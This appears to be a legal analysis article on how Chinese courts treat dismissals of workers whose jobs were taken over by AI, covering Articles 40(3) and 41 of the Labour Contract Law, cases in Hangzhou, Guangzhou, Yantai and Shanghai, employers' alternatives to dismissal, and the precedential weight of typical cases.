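**An occupation that has disappeared.** A publisher employs a proofreader. Within a few years, every other publisher in the country has given proofreading to AI, and nobody hires proofreaders any more. Under Chen's approach, the disappearance of the job across the industry would be good evidence that the publisher could not resist the change. The publisher would also have a reasonable chance of defending the dismissal in Shanghai if it had offered the proofreader a comparable job. It would probably lose in Beijing, where courts treat technological change as an ordinary business risk, and it would also lose on Shen's reading.

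The last publisher to automate can say that it had no choice, though the first clearly had one. But even the last should have seen the change coming if it hired its proofreader after others had begun to automate. The argument that adopting AI is a major change in objective circumstances is therefore strongest for an employer that automates late and hired the worker long ago, but that employer also has the most severance at stake.

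**A small firm that must automate or close.** A translation agency with eight employees is losing money and can survive only if AI takes over one translator's work. The ministry's explanation excludes serious business difficulties from objective circumstances. Beijing's courts have also rejected operating difficulties as a ground, but Shanghai's have accepted continuing losses. The agency might also have a chance in Hangzhou, because the court there distinguished the reasons Zhou's employer gave from downsizing and operational difficulties. This suggests that a struggling company would have had a better case, but that is hard to reconcile with the ministry's text, and the court did not have to decide the point. The agency would still need good evidence of its losses, such as the independent audit report AnJie Broad recommends.

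Dismissing one translator from a staff of eight would cut more than 10% of the workforce, so the agency could also use Article 41 if it followed the layoff procedure. If it had fifteen employees, one dismissal would be less than 7% of the staff, and the agency would need the translator's agreement or a court willing to apply Article 40(3).

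## When a job cannot continue, and what counts as a reasonable alternative

To justify a dismissal under Article 40(3), an employer must prove that there was a major change in objective circumstances, that the change made the contract impossible to perform, and that it held real talks with the worker on new terms. The case of Wei, the Guangzhou designer, is the fullest published example of a court applying the last two requirements to AI.

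### The Guangzhou designer

Wei's employer introduced an AI drawing system and reorganised. It abolished the post of graphic designer and created several new posts, including "full-project designer". China Youth Daily describes this as a job for people with all-round design skills who could take on complex creative projects.

The company negotiated with Wei only about what it would pay him to leave. When they failed to agree, it dismissed him and paid him about 41,000 yuan. Wei argued that the company still did design work and simply wanted to cut its labour costs. He sued in the Nansha District Court for about 36,000 yuan more and won nearly all of it. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which upheld the award on appeal, made the case public on 13 June 2026, according to *公司以AI取代为由裁员被判补赔3.5万* (2026), a post by the Changsha television channel 长沙政法频道. The post gives Wei's total as about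 76,000 yuan.

In court, the company said it had orally offered Wei a job as a full-project designer, but it had no evidence of the conversation. Wei said the company had never discussed the job with him and that he would have taken it. The claim also weakened the rest of the company's case. Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge, reasoned that a company with such a job to offer evidently still needed designers, 央广网 reported.

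Chen found against the company on all three conditions. She treated the reorganisation as the company's own foreseeable business decision, so it did not meet her first condition, which requires an irresistible change.

### When performance becomes impossible

Chen's test for impossibility requires that the technology has substantially and permanently eliminated the old job's function, and that no reasonable effort, such as training or a transfer, could keep the contract going.

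The word "function" is ambiguous. If it means the work itself, an employer that replaces a worker with AI could never pass the test, because the work still gets done, as when software makes the posters a designer used to make. Chen seems to have meant the company's need for a person with the worker's skills, since she relied on its continuing demand for designers. On that reading, an employer can pass the test, but only if it has no comparable work left for people.

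Courts also differ on how much of the company they examine. Chen looked for any place in the company where Wei could use his design skills. The Yantai court looked at the finance department, where the cashier Kang's colleagues still worked. The Shanghai court that ruled against the data analyst Gui accepted that his own position no longer existed. An employer will find it much easier to prove that one post has gone than that nobody in the company still needs the worker's skills.

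Taken literally, the second part of Chen's test would make an employer lose whether or not it had a suitable job to offer. Article 40(3) requires the employer to discuss changes to the contract, and the obvious change is a transfer to another job. But if a suitable job exists, the contract could continue through a transfer, so performance is not impossible.

Chen's criticism of the company suggests a more workable reading. She said it had not proved either that it had trained Wei and he still could not do the work, or that the two sides had talked and found no reasonable alternative. An employer that can prove either has presumably made the reasonable effort she required. A transfer fails if the worker turns down a suitable job, even though the job exists.

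Two Shanghai employers won in roughly this way. One was Gui's. *企业“组织架构调整”是否属于“客观情况发生重大变化”?*, an article by two lawyers at the firm Guantao, describes the other. The company had sold the business that a supplier quality employee worked for and was closing the branch that employed him. It offered him the same job and pay at an affiliate, and he refused. The Shanghai Second Intermediate People's Court upheld his dismissal.

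### Talks about changing the contract

Wei's employer did not meet this condition because it had discussed only how to end the contract. To comply, it needed to discuss a specific new job with Wei before dismissing him.

The Yantai company came closer to meeting the requirement because it considered other posts for Kang. It had employed her since 2015 and had vacancies when it decided to abolish her job in September 2024. But according to 水母网, an assessment form showed that the company had judged her unsuitable for them before the talks began. During the talks, it said it would "not pursue" a transfer. The court concluded that the company had really been negotiating an end to the contract.

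Kang objected that the company had reached its conclusion without trying her in another post or training her. The company's trade union also opposed the dismissal in writing, saying the company had skipped the required talks. Chinese law requires an employer to tell the union its reasons before dismissing someone unilaterally. The union cannot veto the dismissal, but the court cited its objection in ruling for Kang.

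Even if an employer has no suitable vacancy, it should reach that conclusion with the worker during the talks, because the worker may have skills the company does not know about or may accept a job the company assumed was unacceptable. Wei said he would have accepted such a job.

An employer meets the law's requirement to hold talks once it has made a serious proposal and the worker has rejected it.

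### The evidence an employer would need

An employer can still win under Chen's tests. Hong Guibin, the Shanghai employment lawyer, told China Youth Daily that a company should be able to explain why the worker's tasks had to disappear and show that they had disappeared entirely. He thought courts should also consider the state of the business and its market, and what the company did to find the worker another position.

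The table suggests evidence that would help, alongside the gaps that sank the employers in Guangzhou and Yantai.

| What the employer must prove | Evidence that would help | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A major change outside its control | Customer or regulatory demands, data on the whole industry | Wei's employer showed only its own reorganisation |
| The job's function has gone for good | Workload records from before and after, no hiring for similar work | Wei's employer still needed designers, and Kang's finance department was still running |
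| Training or transfer could not save the contract | A list of vacancies, training records, a fair trial in another post | Wei received no training, and Kang's employer ruled her out in advance |
| Talks on new terms failed | Written offers stating duties and pay, minutes, the worker's reply | Wei's employer could not prove its oral offer |

Suppose a market research company with 40 employees has had one typist since 2012, who transcribes recorded interviews. Clients now insist on software transcripts, and the company's competitors no longer employ typists. Its other staff are interviewers and statisticians. The company offers the typist a job as an interviewer on the same pay, with two months' training, and she refuses by email. The company could meet Chen's requirements on impossibility and on the talks. It would also have a credible argument that the change was irresistible, although a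 Beijing court would probably reject it.

The company's case would be much weaker if it had just hired someone to correct the software's transcripts. The typist could probably do that job, so the company would have to offer it to her.

Most of this evidence, such as minutes of meetings, has to exist before the dismissal. If a company first mentions a transfer offer in court, the court is likely to treat it as it treated the offer from Wei's employer. Workers also need evidence from before the dismissal, and in Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026), Chen advised them to keep records of the reorganisation, the abolition of the post and the talks.

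### What makes another job reasonable

Article 40(3) sets no standard for how good the employer's offer must be, but courts have required it to be reasonable. Much of the guidance on what is reasonable comes from transfer disputes unrelated to AI.

In November 2019 courts and labour authorities from Shanghai, Jiangsu, Anhui and Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, agreed on how to treat transfers a worker has not accepted, as Guantao's *简评“三省一市劳动争议研讨会纪要”* explains. An employer may move a worker if the contract or company rules provide for it. If they do not, the worker must still comply when the business genuinely needs the move and neither pay nor other working conditions get worse.

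These rules cover transfers that an employer can impose. An offer made in talks under Article 40(3) can reasonably be somewhat worse than the existing job, since the worker can refuse it and the talks are meant to find terms both sides can accept. If only an equally good job counted as a reasonable offer, the employer could often impose the transfer and would have little need for talks.

In a Nanjing case, two courts found it lawful to dismiss a shop manager who had refused a transfer to a lower-paid job. 紫牛新闻's *拒绝同城调岗被解雇，拿了30万补偿还要赔偿？* (2026) describes a clothing company that closed most of its five shops in the city. In December 2024 it closed the one managed by an employee surnamed Wang, and offered Wang a choice between leaving with N+1 and becoming a sales consultant at another branch. The transfer would have cut Wang's basic pay from about 15,000 yuan a month to about 10,000. Wang refused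 both options, and the company ended the contract and paid about 300,000 yuan.

Wang's offer looks very similar to Zhou's. Both workers would have lost their rank, and Wang's basic pay would have fallen by a third, against 40% for Zhou. That difference probably doesn't explain why Wang's employer won and Zhou's lost. Wang's shop had closed, and by June 2025 the company had only one shop left in Nanjing. The Nanjing courts therefore saw a shrinking business offering what it had left, whereas Zhou's employer wanted to pay him less because software had become cheaper. Wang's contract also allowed the company to assign staff to other outlets in the same city, while no account of Zhou's case mentions such a clause.

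This suggests that courts judge an offer partly by the reason for it. A large pay cut is easier to defend when the employer has lost the revenue that paid the old wage than when it still has that revenue and AI has reduced its costs.

The Nanjing court listed other factors for judging a transfer:

- whether the business needs it or the employer is targeting one person
- how far it changes the worker's duties, rank, location, shifts and pay structure
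- whether it is humiliating or punitive, such as making an executive a gatekeeper
- whether the worker has the skills, qualifications and health for the new job

An alternative job can be unreasonable even if the pay stays the same. In Hunan, a livestock company abolished the post of an electrician surnamed Long, who maintained farmers' video equipment, and told him to become a pig breeder. It kept his pay the same and promised three months' training. The court held that the transfer was a fundamental breach of contract and awarded Long 13,586 yuan, according to *突然被领导调去养猪*, an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. Retraining helps when it builds on what the worker already does, but Long's new job was unrelated to his trade.

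Location can also matter, although the best-known example was decided on another ground. The Guantao lawyers describe a regional manager in Changchun, in north-east China, whose company merged two sales regions and offered him a post at the same rank and pay in Shanghai, about 1,400 kilometres away. He won in the Jilin High Court because it found no major change in objective circumstances, so the quality of the offer could not change the result.

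An employer also has to justify a demotion. 袁, 李 and 严 (2026) report on a company in Nantong, Jiangsu, that demoted an employee after a manager scored him 53 out of 100 in a performance review, compared with the 94.8 he had given himself. The court held that the employer had to prove that the demotion and pay cut were lawful and reasonable, and found that the manager had no data to support the lowest scores. An employer that wants to pay someone less because AI has made the work simpler could face the same difficulty, and would need records showing how the duties had changed.

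### Zhou's offer and two better ones

Suppose Zhou's employer had made him one of two other offers. The first is a job designing difficult test questions for the AI model, at the same rank and the same salary of 25,000 yuan, after three months' paid training. The second is similar work at the same rank for 22,500 yuan, a 10% cut.

| | Actual offer | Equal pay and retraining | 10% pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
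| Monthly pay | 15,000 yuan | 25,000 yuan | 22,500 yuan |
| Loss per year | 120,000 yuan | None | 30,000 yuan |
| Reasonable offer? | No, the court held | Very probably | Probably, with a good reason for the cut |
| Could the employer impose it? | No, unless the contract allowed it | Probably, if the business needed it | No, unless the contract allowed it |

The job with equal pay resembles the one Gui refused in Shanghai, and it is closer to Zhou's old work than store management was to data analysis, so it would be hard to call unreasonable. The main risks for the employer are that the job might not be a real position, or that Zhou might be unable to do it even after training.

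The 10% cut is harder to assess, because no fixed percentage separates a reasonable cut from an unreasonable one. The Nanjing court said the answer depends on the case. The Yantai court advised employers against cutting wages "substantially", but 10% may not count as substantial. A cut of 2,500 yuan a month would be easier to justify if the new job carried less responsibility, and harder if Zhou did equally demanding work for a profitable company.

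Even a good offer could not have made up for the lack of a major change in the Hangzhou case, but the equal-pay offer might well have been decisive in the Shanghai case.

Zhou could safely refuse the job he was offered because it paid 40% less, but refusing the equal-pay job would have been risky because the employer might have been able to dismiss him for fault. The Nanjing court warned that a worker who rejects a reasonable transfer and keeps reporting to the old post may be treated as absent without leave. Based on the calculation of Zhou's award above, he could then have received nothing instead of 573,390 yuan.

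## How employers can still cut jobs, and what they have done

After the Hangzhou ruling, a company that has automated work with AI can still negotiate departures with its staff, let fixed-term contracts expire, leave vacancies unfilled, use fewer contractors or carry out an economic layoff. Taylor Wessing, writing about the Beijing mapping case three months before the Hangzhou ruling, suggested agreements and economic layoffs to employers that needed to cut costs.

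### Agreed departures

An agreement under Article 36 needs no legal ground and no notice period. The two sides can agree on more than the statutory severance. Even workers the law protects from no-fault dismissal, such as pregnant women, may accept an offer to leave. The agreement is invalid if the employer obtained it by deception or coercion.

A resignation is cheaper still, because the employer normally owes no severance. This gives a company a reason to make staff want to leave, but cutting their pay without consent is risky. A worker who resigns because the employer has not paid the full wage can claim severance. If Zhou's employer had kept him on and cut his pay to 15,000 yuan a month without his consent, he could probably have resigned and claimed it.

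### Expiring contracts, contractors and vacancies

When a fixed-term contract expires, the employer can usually let the worker go without giving a reason, so it does not matter whether AI has taken over the job. The employer owes severance unless it offered to renew on the same or better terms and the worker refused.

Letting fixed-term contracts expire is most useful for cutting recent recruits, because a worker who has completed two consecutive fixed-term contracts, or ten years' service, can generally ask for an open-ended contract. An employer that unlawfully refuses one owes double wages for every month that follows. If a worker is pregnant or on protected sick leave when the contract runs out, it continues until the protection ends.

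Even then, waiting for a contract to expire may cost an employer more than dismissing the worker illegally. Suppose a graduate earns 10,000 yuan a month on a first two-year contract, and AI takes over her work after 18 months. Keeping her until the contract expires costs 80,000 yuan, made up of 60,000 in wages and 20,000 in severance. Dismissing her immediately without a legal ground costs 40,000, provided she does not ask for her job back.

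Part-time staff have less protection. If someone works no more than 24 hours a week and an average of no more than four hours a day for an employer, either side can end the arrangement at any time, and the employer owes no severance.

Companies also use labour dispatch, in which an agency employs workers and sends them to a client. The law restricts dispatch to temporary, auxiliary and substitute posts. When an assignment ends, the client can decline to renew it, but the agency remains the employer. The agency must give dispatched workers contracts of at least two years and pay them the local minimum wage while they have no assignment.

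A company that outsources work can also end its agreement with the contractor, subject to the agreement's terms. The contractor must then decide what to do with its own employees. It might be able to argue more convincingly than its client that there was a major change in objective circumstances, since it did not choose the automation. However, a Beijing court could well treat the loss of a customer as an ordinary business risk.

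Finally, the Labour Contract Law does not require companies to replace employees who leave or to recruit graduates. A company can therefore shrink its workforce by freezing hiring, which leaves no dismissal for a court to review.

### Economic layoffs, step by step

Article 41 is the main route for dismissing a group of workers who have not agreed to go. A company that wanted to use it because of AI would have to do the following:

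1. **Check the numbers.** The company must need to cut at least 20 people, or at least 10% of its staff.
2. **Establish a ground.** For AI this would normally be a major technological innovation, a term the law does not define.
3. **Change contracts first.** The innovation ground applies only if the company still needs to cut staff after changing employment contracts, for example by moving people to other work.
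4. **Explain and listen.** The company must explain the situation to the trade union or the whole staff 30 days in advance and hear their opinions.
5. **Report the plan.** It must report its layoff plan to the local labour authority before it dismisses anyone.
6. **Select the workers.** It must respect the rules on who is protected and who has priority to stay.
7. **Pay severance.** If it recruits again within six months, it must also notify the people it laid off and prefer them over equally suitable applicants.

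Under the 10% rule, Article 41 can apply to layoffs at very small companies. In a Shanghai case described in *裁减2人也要报告政府合适吗?*, an article from the law firm Guantao (观韬中茂), a struggling company laid off two of its 11 employees. It held a staff meeting and reported its plan, and the court found the dismissal lawful. Zhou's employer could have used this route to dismiss him alone only if it had ten or fewer employees.

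The third step can take a company below the Article 41 threshold. Suppose a company with 300 employees gives the work of 24 customer service agents to AI, and six of them accept other posts. The company then needs to lay off only 18 people, which is fewer than 20 and 6% of its staff, so Article 41 no longer applies and the company loses the easiest legal ground for dismissing them.

The selection rules protect two groups. A company may not lay off the following workers at all:

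- workers exposed to occupational disease hazards who have not had the required medical check before leaving, or whose suspected disease doctors are still investigating
- workers who have lost some or all of their ability to work through an occupational disease or an injury at work
- workers in a protected period of treatment for illness or for an injury outside work
- women who are pregnant, on maternity leave or nursing
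- workers with at least 15 years' continuous service who are less than five years from retirement

Two other groups only have priority to stay: workers with open-ended or relatively long fixed-term contracts, and workers who support a child or an elderly relative in a household where nobody else has a job. Zhou had a young son and parents to support, but he would have qualified on family grounds only if nobody else in his household was working.

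Before the current wave of AI, employers rarely relied on technological innovation to justify layoffs. In *六省市经济性裁员案调研报告*, the Guantao lawyer Hu Yanlai analysed 175 first-instance judgments on layoffs from 2014 to 2017, covering Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. He found a statutory ground for the layoff in 85 of them, including serious business difficulty in 60 and technological innovation in three.

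Employers lost 61 of the 175 cases. In 27 of these, they had failed to report their plan to the labour authority. Only one employer lost because the court did not accept that there had been a major technological innovation. Procedure was evidently a greater risk than the choice of legal ground. But the study included few innovation cases, all older than today's language models, so it gives little indication of whether a court would accept a new AI system as a "major" innovation.

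### Whether the government must approve a layoff

The Chinese text of Article 41, reproduced in CECC's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China*, requires the employer to report (报告) its layoff plan to the labour authority but gives the authority no power to reject it. The English version in China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012) likewise requires the employer to "submit its plan" and does not mention approval. 斯凯, the commentator on Huxiu, is therefore wrong to describe the report as a compulsory approval.

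The mistake is understandable, because labour offices can make layoffs difficult without a formal veto. Hu writes that officials may check only the formalities, but they often avoid issuing a receipt because the company may sue them if they refuse a plan, and they may be blamed for the layoffs if they accept every plan. Without a receipt, a company may struggle to prove that it reported the layoffs. Courts in most of the regions Hu studied treated an unreported layoff as unlawful, although some Beijing decisions did not.

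The labour ministry tried to deal with this in a 2014 draft regulation, *企业裁减人员规定*, which it published for comment. Labour offices would have had to issue a receipt on the spot for a complete report, and the company could have started the layoffs ten days later. Companies with grounds for a layoff would also have had to give the union or staff, and the labour authority, 30 days' notice before agreeing departures with 20 or more people. The Labour Contract Law has no such rule for agreed departures, so a company can avoid the Article 41 procedure if enough of its staff accept an offer to leave.

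### What companies have done

Most of the evidence on how Chinese companies are cutting jobs comes from interviews and anecdotes. *For China’s tech workers, AI ‘optimisation’ sounds like ‘unemployment’* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article from June, describes months of quiet job cuts in the technology industry. Company insiders and recruiters said that firms including Baidu and Xiaomi had been trimming their teams. According to screenshots on social media, the delivery company Meituan would cut up to half of its product jobs by the end of June, but Meituan denied this.

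Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report from August, does not say how the company ended the contracts. So many dismissals at once would normally require the Article 41 procedure, but individual agreements to end the contracts would not. The report also gives no date for the cuts, so they may have come before the Hangzhou ruling.

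The same report describes a company that made educational videos for children. After its parent company laid off about half of the 13 scriptwriters, one of those who remained, Wang Zhicheng, resigned to work independently. The company probably paid him no severance, unless he negotiated a payment.

The broadest figures come from a November Bloomberg report, which the Russian news agency Prime summarised in *Волны увольнений* (2026). A study of almost 10 million online vacancies found that hiring for jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 10 percentage points more than hiring for less exposed jobs. Bloomberg also reported "quiet layoffs" at leading technology companies in 2026, affecting up to 30% of staff in some departments. Some companies had merged the jobs of programmer and designer.

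The vacancy figures compare a very large number of jobs, so they are better evidence of a change in hiring than any single anecdote. But they do not show why companies hired fewer people. A company may have stopped advertising for programmers because AI now writes its code, because its sales are falling, or because it fears that programmers will be expensive to dismiss later. Only the last reason could be an effect of the court rulings.

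斯凯 says that in a hiring freeze, a manager can wait about three months after someone leaves to see whether the remaining staff can cover the work with AI. If nothing goes wrong, the post is cut. A human resources employee at an internet company said three posts in the department had gone unfilled in this way in 2026. A computer science graduate who applied to more than twenty companies said most of them told him after the final interview that they had frozen the job.

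Zhou has also had trouble finding work since his dismissal. According to 斯凯, he spends his days sending out applications and sometimes finds that a company has frozen a job three days after he applied. 斯凯 gives no source for these details. Zhou's age may be part of the reason. Michigan Public noted in August that many Chinese technology companies consider 35 too old.

### Whether protection moves the cuts to other workers

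Sceptics argue that court rulings protect people in secure jobs while companies cut costs at everyone else's expense. Stephen G. wrote in *China on AI Job Loss*, an article about the earlier Beijing case, that companies often get round employment protection through attrition, short contracts and labour dispatch. On this view, a ruling like Zhou's could even harm graduates, because companies hire fewer people when they expect trouble dismissing them.

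Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 in China could not find a job in June, Michigan Public reported. It interviewed Elowen Wu, an economics graduate whose internship at an AI start-up left her afraid that AI would replace her. Wu thought legal protection was necessary, but protection against dismissal does little for someone who has not yet found a permanent job.

However, the Hangzhou ruling probably did not cause the hiring freezes. 斯凯 says the cuts to outsourced staff and the freeze on graduate recruitment in technology and entertainment came in March 2026, the month before the court published the case. The Beijing decision had been public since December and may have had some influence. But 斯凯 also cites a Fortune report that 66% of chief executives of listed American companies planned to freeze or reduce hiring for the rest of 2026. American employers can generally dismiss workers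 without giving a reason, so they must have had other motives.

China's weak economy is another possible explanation. The property market began to shrink about five years ago, and the Bloomberg report describes a labour market that has been weak ever since. Employers with poor sales would be cautious about hiring even if AI did not exist and dismissing workers cost nothing.

Comparing cities would better test whether fear of unlawful termination is causing the hiring freezes. Shanghai courts have been more willing than Beijing courts to let employers dismiss staff after a reorganisation. If that fear is the cause, hiring for jobs exposed to AI should have fallen further in Beijing, after allowing for differences between the two cities' industries. The national vacancy figures cannot show whether it did.

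### How a higher price changes the bargaining

The main reply to the sceptics is that the rulings can help workers who never go to court. If a worker would probably win, they have less reason to accept a low offer and the employer has more reason to raise it.

Suppose an employer is ready to dismiss a worker earning 10,000 yuan a month under Article 40(3), with an extra month's pay instead of notice. The table shows what the worker would get if he sued, and what he could expect on average if his chance of winning were 30% or if favourable rulings raised it to 90%. Both percentages are invented, and the figures ignore legal costs and delay.

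| Length of service | If he loses (N+1) | If he wins (2N) | Average at 30% | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan |
| 3 years 4 months | 45,000 yuan | 70,000 yuan | 52,500 yuan | 67,500 yuan |
| 10 years | 110,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan | 137,000 yuan | 191,000 yuan |

The better odds are worth 54,000 yuan to the worker with ten years' service, so a sensible employer would raise its offer accordingly. They are worth nothing to the worker with one year's service unless he wants his job back. So the bargaining argument is sound for established employees, but the sceptics' point about newcomers still stands.

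Workers' protection also depends on their willingness to sue. Stephen G. reports that many users of the Chinese forum Zhihu thought employers risked little, because most workers avoid arbitration, partly for fear that a record of it will put off future employers. Some users wrongly believed that an employer that lost would pay only the severance it already owed, when it would owe double that amount (2N). The Beijing map data collector won 791,815 yuan.

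But the users are right that an employer can save money if few workers sue. Suppose a company dismisses 20 of the workers with ten years' service and pays each N+1, or 2.2 million yuan in all. If two of them sue and win, it pays another 180,000 yuan. Settling with all 20 for 150,000 yuan each would have cost 3 million. Settling would cost less only if at least nine of the 20 were likely to sue and win.

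Publicity about Zhou's case may have made workers more willing to sue, but winning took him more than a year. Eli Friedman, a Cornell University professor who studies labour in China, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. If he is right, what an employer pays for an unlawful dismissal will continue to depend mainly on whether the worker is willing to bring a case.

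## Whether the ruling is a precedent

A worker who brings a similar case in another Chinese city can show the judge the Hangzhou ruling, but the judge does not have to follow it. In common-law countries such as England, a higher court's decision on a point of law binds the courts below it. Chinese judges base their decisions on legislation and on judicial interpretations, which are the Supreme People's Court's general rules on how to apply legislation. Earlier judgments also matter, but how much depends on who selected them and how.

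### Four kinds of Chinese case

| Kind of case | Who selects it | What a later judge must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | Nobody | Nothing, though the judge may find it persuasive |
| Typical case | The court or agency that publishes it | Nothing, though the judge may treat it as guidance |
| Entry in the case database | Supreme People's Court | Search the database, consider similar entries and respond if a party cites one |
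| Guiding case | Adjudication committee of the Supreme People's Court | Refer to it in similar disputes and respond if a party cites it |

Guiding cases are rare. The Supreme People's Court issued 20 in 2025, compared with 641 typical cases, according to Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). Chinese courts also put almost 11 million ordinary judgments online that year.

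*2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on legal scholar Susan Finder's blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, explains how the ranks work. Guo Feng, a former judge, describes guiding cases as "de facto binding". A judge deciding a new dispute with similar basic facts and a similar legal issue should refer to the guiding case's main points. But the judge can cite the case only as a reason, and still needs a statute or judicial interpretation as the legal basis for the decision.

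The case database opened in early 2024 and held 5,216 "reference cases" by late December 2025. The main drafters of its rules rank reference cases above every other kind of case except guiding cases. The Supreme People's Court has published typical cases in its official gazette since 1985. No official rule defines typical cases or ranks them against one another, although lawyers generally give the most weight to those in the gazette. Courts use typical cases to guide judges, signal policy and teach the public about the law.

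Suppose a translator in Chengdu loses her job to AI and her lawyer cites the Hangzhou ruling. Because the ruling is a typical case, the judge could decide for the employer without mentioning it. If the ruling were in the database, the judge would have to respond to it in the judgment. If it were a guiding case, the judge would normally have to follow its reasoning or explain why the translator's case was different.

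### Where the Hangzhou ruling stands

The Hangzhou court published the ruling in a set that the Hangzhou government calls "typical examples of protecting the rights of AI enterprises and workers". The ruling is therefore a typical case, but because a city court selected it, it probably carries less weight nationally than one from the Supreme People's Court.

The ruling matters more inside Hangzhou, because a district judge there who ruled for an employer on very similar facts could expect the intermediate court to reverse the decision on appeal.

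Many press reports gave the ruling a higher rank. *China draws line on AI job cuts as court backs fired worker* (Li, 2026) called it a "guiding precedent", and Caixin Global wrote that the courts had set "a significant precedent". The New York Times article in The Star referred to a "special designation" that marked the ruling as a model for future cases. The designation was presumably "typical case".

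Some of the confusion comes from translation. The Chinese word for "typical" in this context, 典型, can also mean "model" or "exemplary". Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reports that the court wanted its judgment to be seen as an "exemplary case" that could guide future rulings. That fairly describes a typical case, but "guiding precedent" is misleading because it suggests a guiding case, which only the Supreme People's Court can issue.

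Jiang Xiaotong, Zhou's lawyer, also called the case precedent-setting and told the New York Times that other courts could follow it. Other courts can do so but are not required to.

### What the Supreme People's Court has done

There is no sign that, by early December 2026, the Supreme People's Court had made the ruling a guiding case or issued a rule on dismissing workers because of AI. An entry in the case database is harder to rule out, because the database contains thousands of cases and few make the news.

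The Supreme People's Court issued its first general document on AI disputes, the opinions *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), on 7 September 2026. It has 24 articles in five parts, which cover general principles, civil wrongs such as deepfakes, intellectual property, procedure and crime, and the courts' own working methods. No part deals with dismissal. The introduction names eight laws as the basis for the opinions, and the Labour Contract Law is not among them.

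One of the general principles is that courts should better protect people's livelihoods in the digital age. A dismissed worker's lawyer could quote this, but it does not help a judge decide whether adopting AI is a major change in objective circumstances.

How the court drafted the opinions may explain why they leave out dismissal. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026), the court's research office led the work, with a major contribution from its intellectual property division. The document is also a policy statement, not a judicial interpretation. Interpretations are meant to last and usually take a long time to draft.

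The court deliberately left some questions open, including whether AI-generated content can have copyright. Its newspaper, People's Court Daily, reported that the court would first guide judges on such questions through reference cases and an internal question-and-answer platform, and make rules once it had more experience. The newspaper does not list dismissal among these questions, so there is no evidence that the court considered it and postponed a decision. If the court wants to give guidance on AI dismissals, a database entry would be a natural first step. It could equally choose Zhou's case or one with a fuller test, such as that of Wei, the Guangzhou designer.

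Until then, courts in different cities can keep reaching different results. The Hangzhou ruling does not prevent a Shanghai judge from following the reasoning of the Shanghai court that upheld the data analyst Gui's dismissal.

### Publicity before Labour Day

The Hangzhou court made sure the case would get attention by publishing it just before International Workers' Day. Such timing is not unusual. Supreme People's Court Monitor notes that the Supreme People's Court and the All-China Women's Federation have released child-protection cases to coincide with Children's Day. The timing gives the ruling no extra legal weight.

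State media then helped spread the news. Wang's article in China Daily relayed a report by China Media Group, the state broadcaster, and the Hangzhou government put an English account on its website. From this publicity, employers could learn that blaming AI might not protect them from a claim, and workers that they could win one. Jiang said people had become far more willing to use the law to defend their rights.

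The publicity did not change the ruling's legal status. A Xinhua report or a repost on the State Council's website can bring a case to many more readers and may suggest that officials like its message, but neither can make a judgment binding on other courts. A repost also does not mean that the State Council has reviewed the judgment and endorsed its reasoning.

### Similar decisions in other cities

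The New York Times counted Zhou's case as the third in which the Chinese government had highlighted a ruling in favor of a worker displaced by AI. Its article describes only one of the other two, the Beijing arbitration over the map data collector. The remaining case cannot be Wei's, because the Guangzhou court made that case public in June, after the article appeared.

Five disputes in which technology replaced a worker are known in some detail.

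| City | Worker | What took over the work | Final reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Gui, data analyst | Business software | Employer won |
| Beijing | Liu, map data collector | AI | Worker won |
| Hangzhou | Zhou, quality assurance supervisor | AI | Worker won |
| Guangzhou | Wei, graphic designer | AI | Worker won |
| Yantai | Kang, cashier | Automated financial system | Worker won |

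Workers won all three disputes about AI in the narrow sense. This is a poor guide to how often workers win in general, because courts and labour bureaus choose which cases to publicise, and officials who want to warn employers will choose cases that employers lost. Even Wei lost at arbitration, and a worker who gave up then would probably never have appeared in the news.

### How fast disputes are growing

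The Hangzhou court reported that labour and personnel disputes rose by 61.68% in 2025, according to a June article in Workers' Daily. Zhu reports that courts across China accepted only 10.8% more cases of all kinds that year.

But the Hangzhou figure covers all labour disputes, not just those about AI. The court said that AI had created new kinds of dispute, but the article does not give a separate number for them. If 2 of every 100 disputes in 2024 had been about AI and that number had tripled in 2025, AI would account for only 4 of the 62 additional cases. The increase also came before the court published Zhou's case, so the ruling cannot have caused it.

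Wu Bowen, a judge at the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court, told Workers' Daily that disputes involving AI were still a small share of labour cases but growing noticeably. He had seen them in programming, design, data entry, telephone customer service, assembly work and basic translation. Some were about layoffs, and others were about pay cuts, transfers, extra work or the use of workers' personal information.

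A broad count of AI cases would include disputes over automated management, even when AI had not replaced any workers. In Suzhou, a restaurant company gave each employee 12 safety points a year and used software that started a dismissal when the balance fell below zero. One worker lost 12 points over expired tofu skin and 4 more for not following the handwashing procedure. The company withdrew the first two automatic notices but dismissed him after the third. Without needing a special law on AI, a district court awarded him more than 27,000 yuan because using a scoring system did not relieve the employer of its duty to check the facts and hear his side.

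### National policy or ordinary dismissal law

The New York Times article presents the rulings as a sign that Chinese courts are "being enlisted" to protect workers from AI. The Chinese government wants companies to adopt AI quickly but worries about unemployment and public anger. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told the newspaper that official language and policy documents were increasingly moving towards a "backstop for employees". In March, a commentary by Xinhua criticised companies that treated AI as a way to cut staff. The government's annual work report for 2026 called for better measures to promote employment as AI develops.

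China's court system makes this reading plausible. The courts are formally part of the Party and state's system of governance, and judges speak of their duty to "serve the greater situation", or support national priorities. The Supreme People's Court included employment in its work plan for 2026. Its president, Zhang Jun, prefers to convey policy through typical cases because courts can issue them faster than formal rules. The Hangzhou court's advice to companies on training and transfers also fits this pattern, since an experienced judge told Finder that courts have performance indicators for giving such advice.

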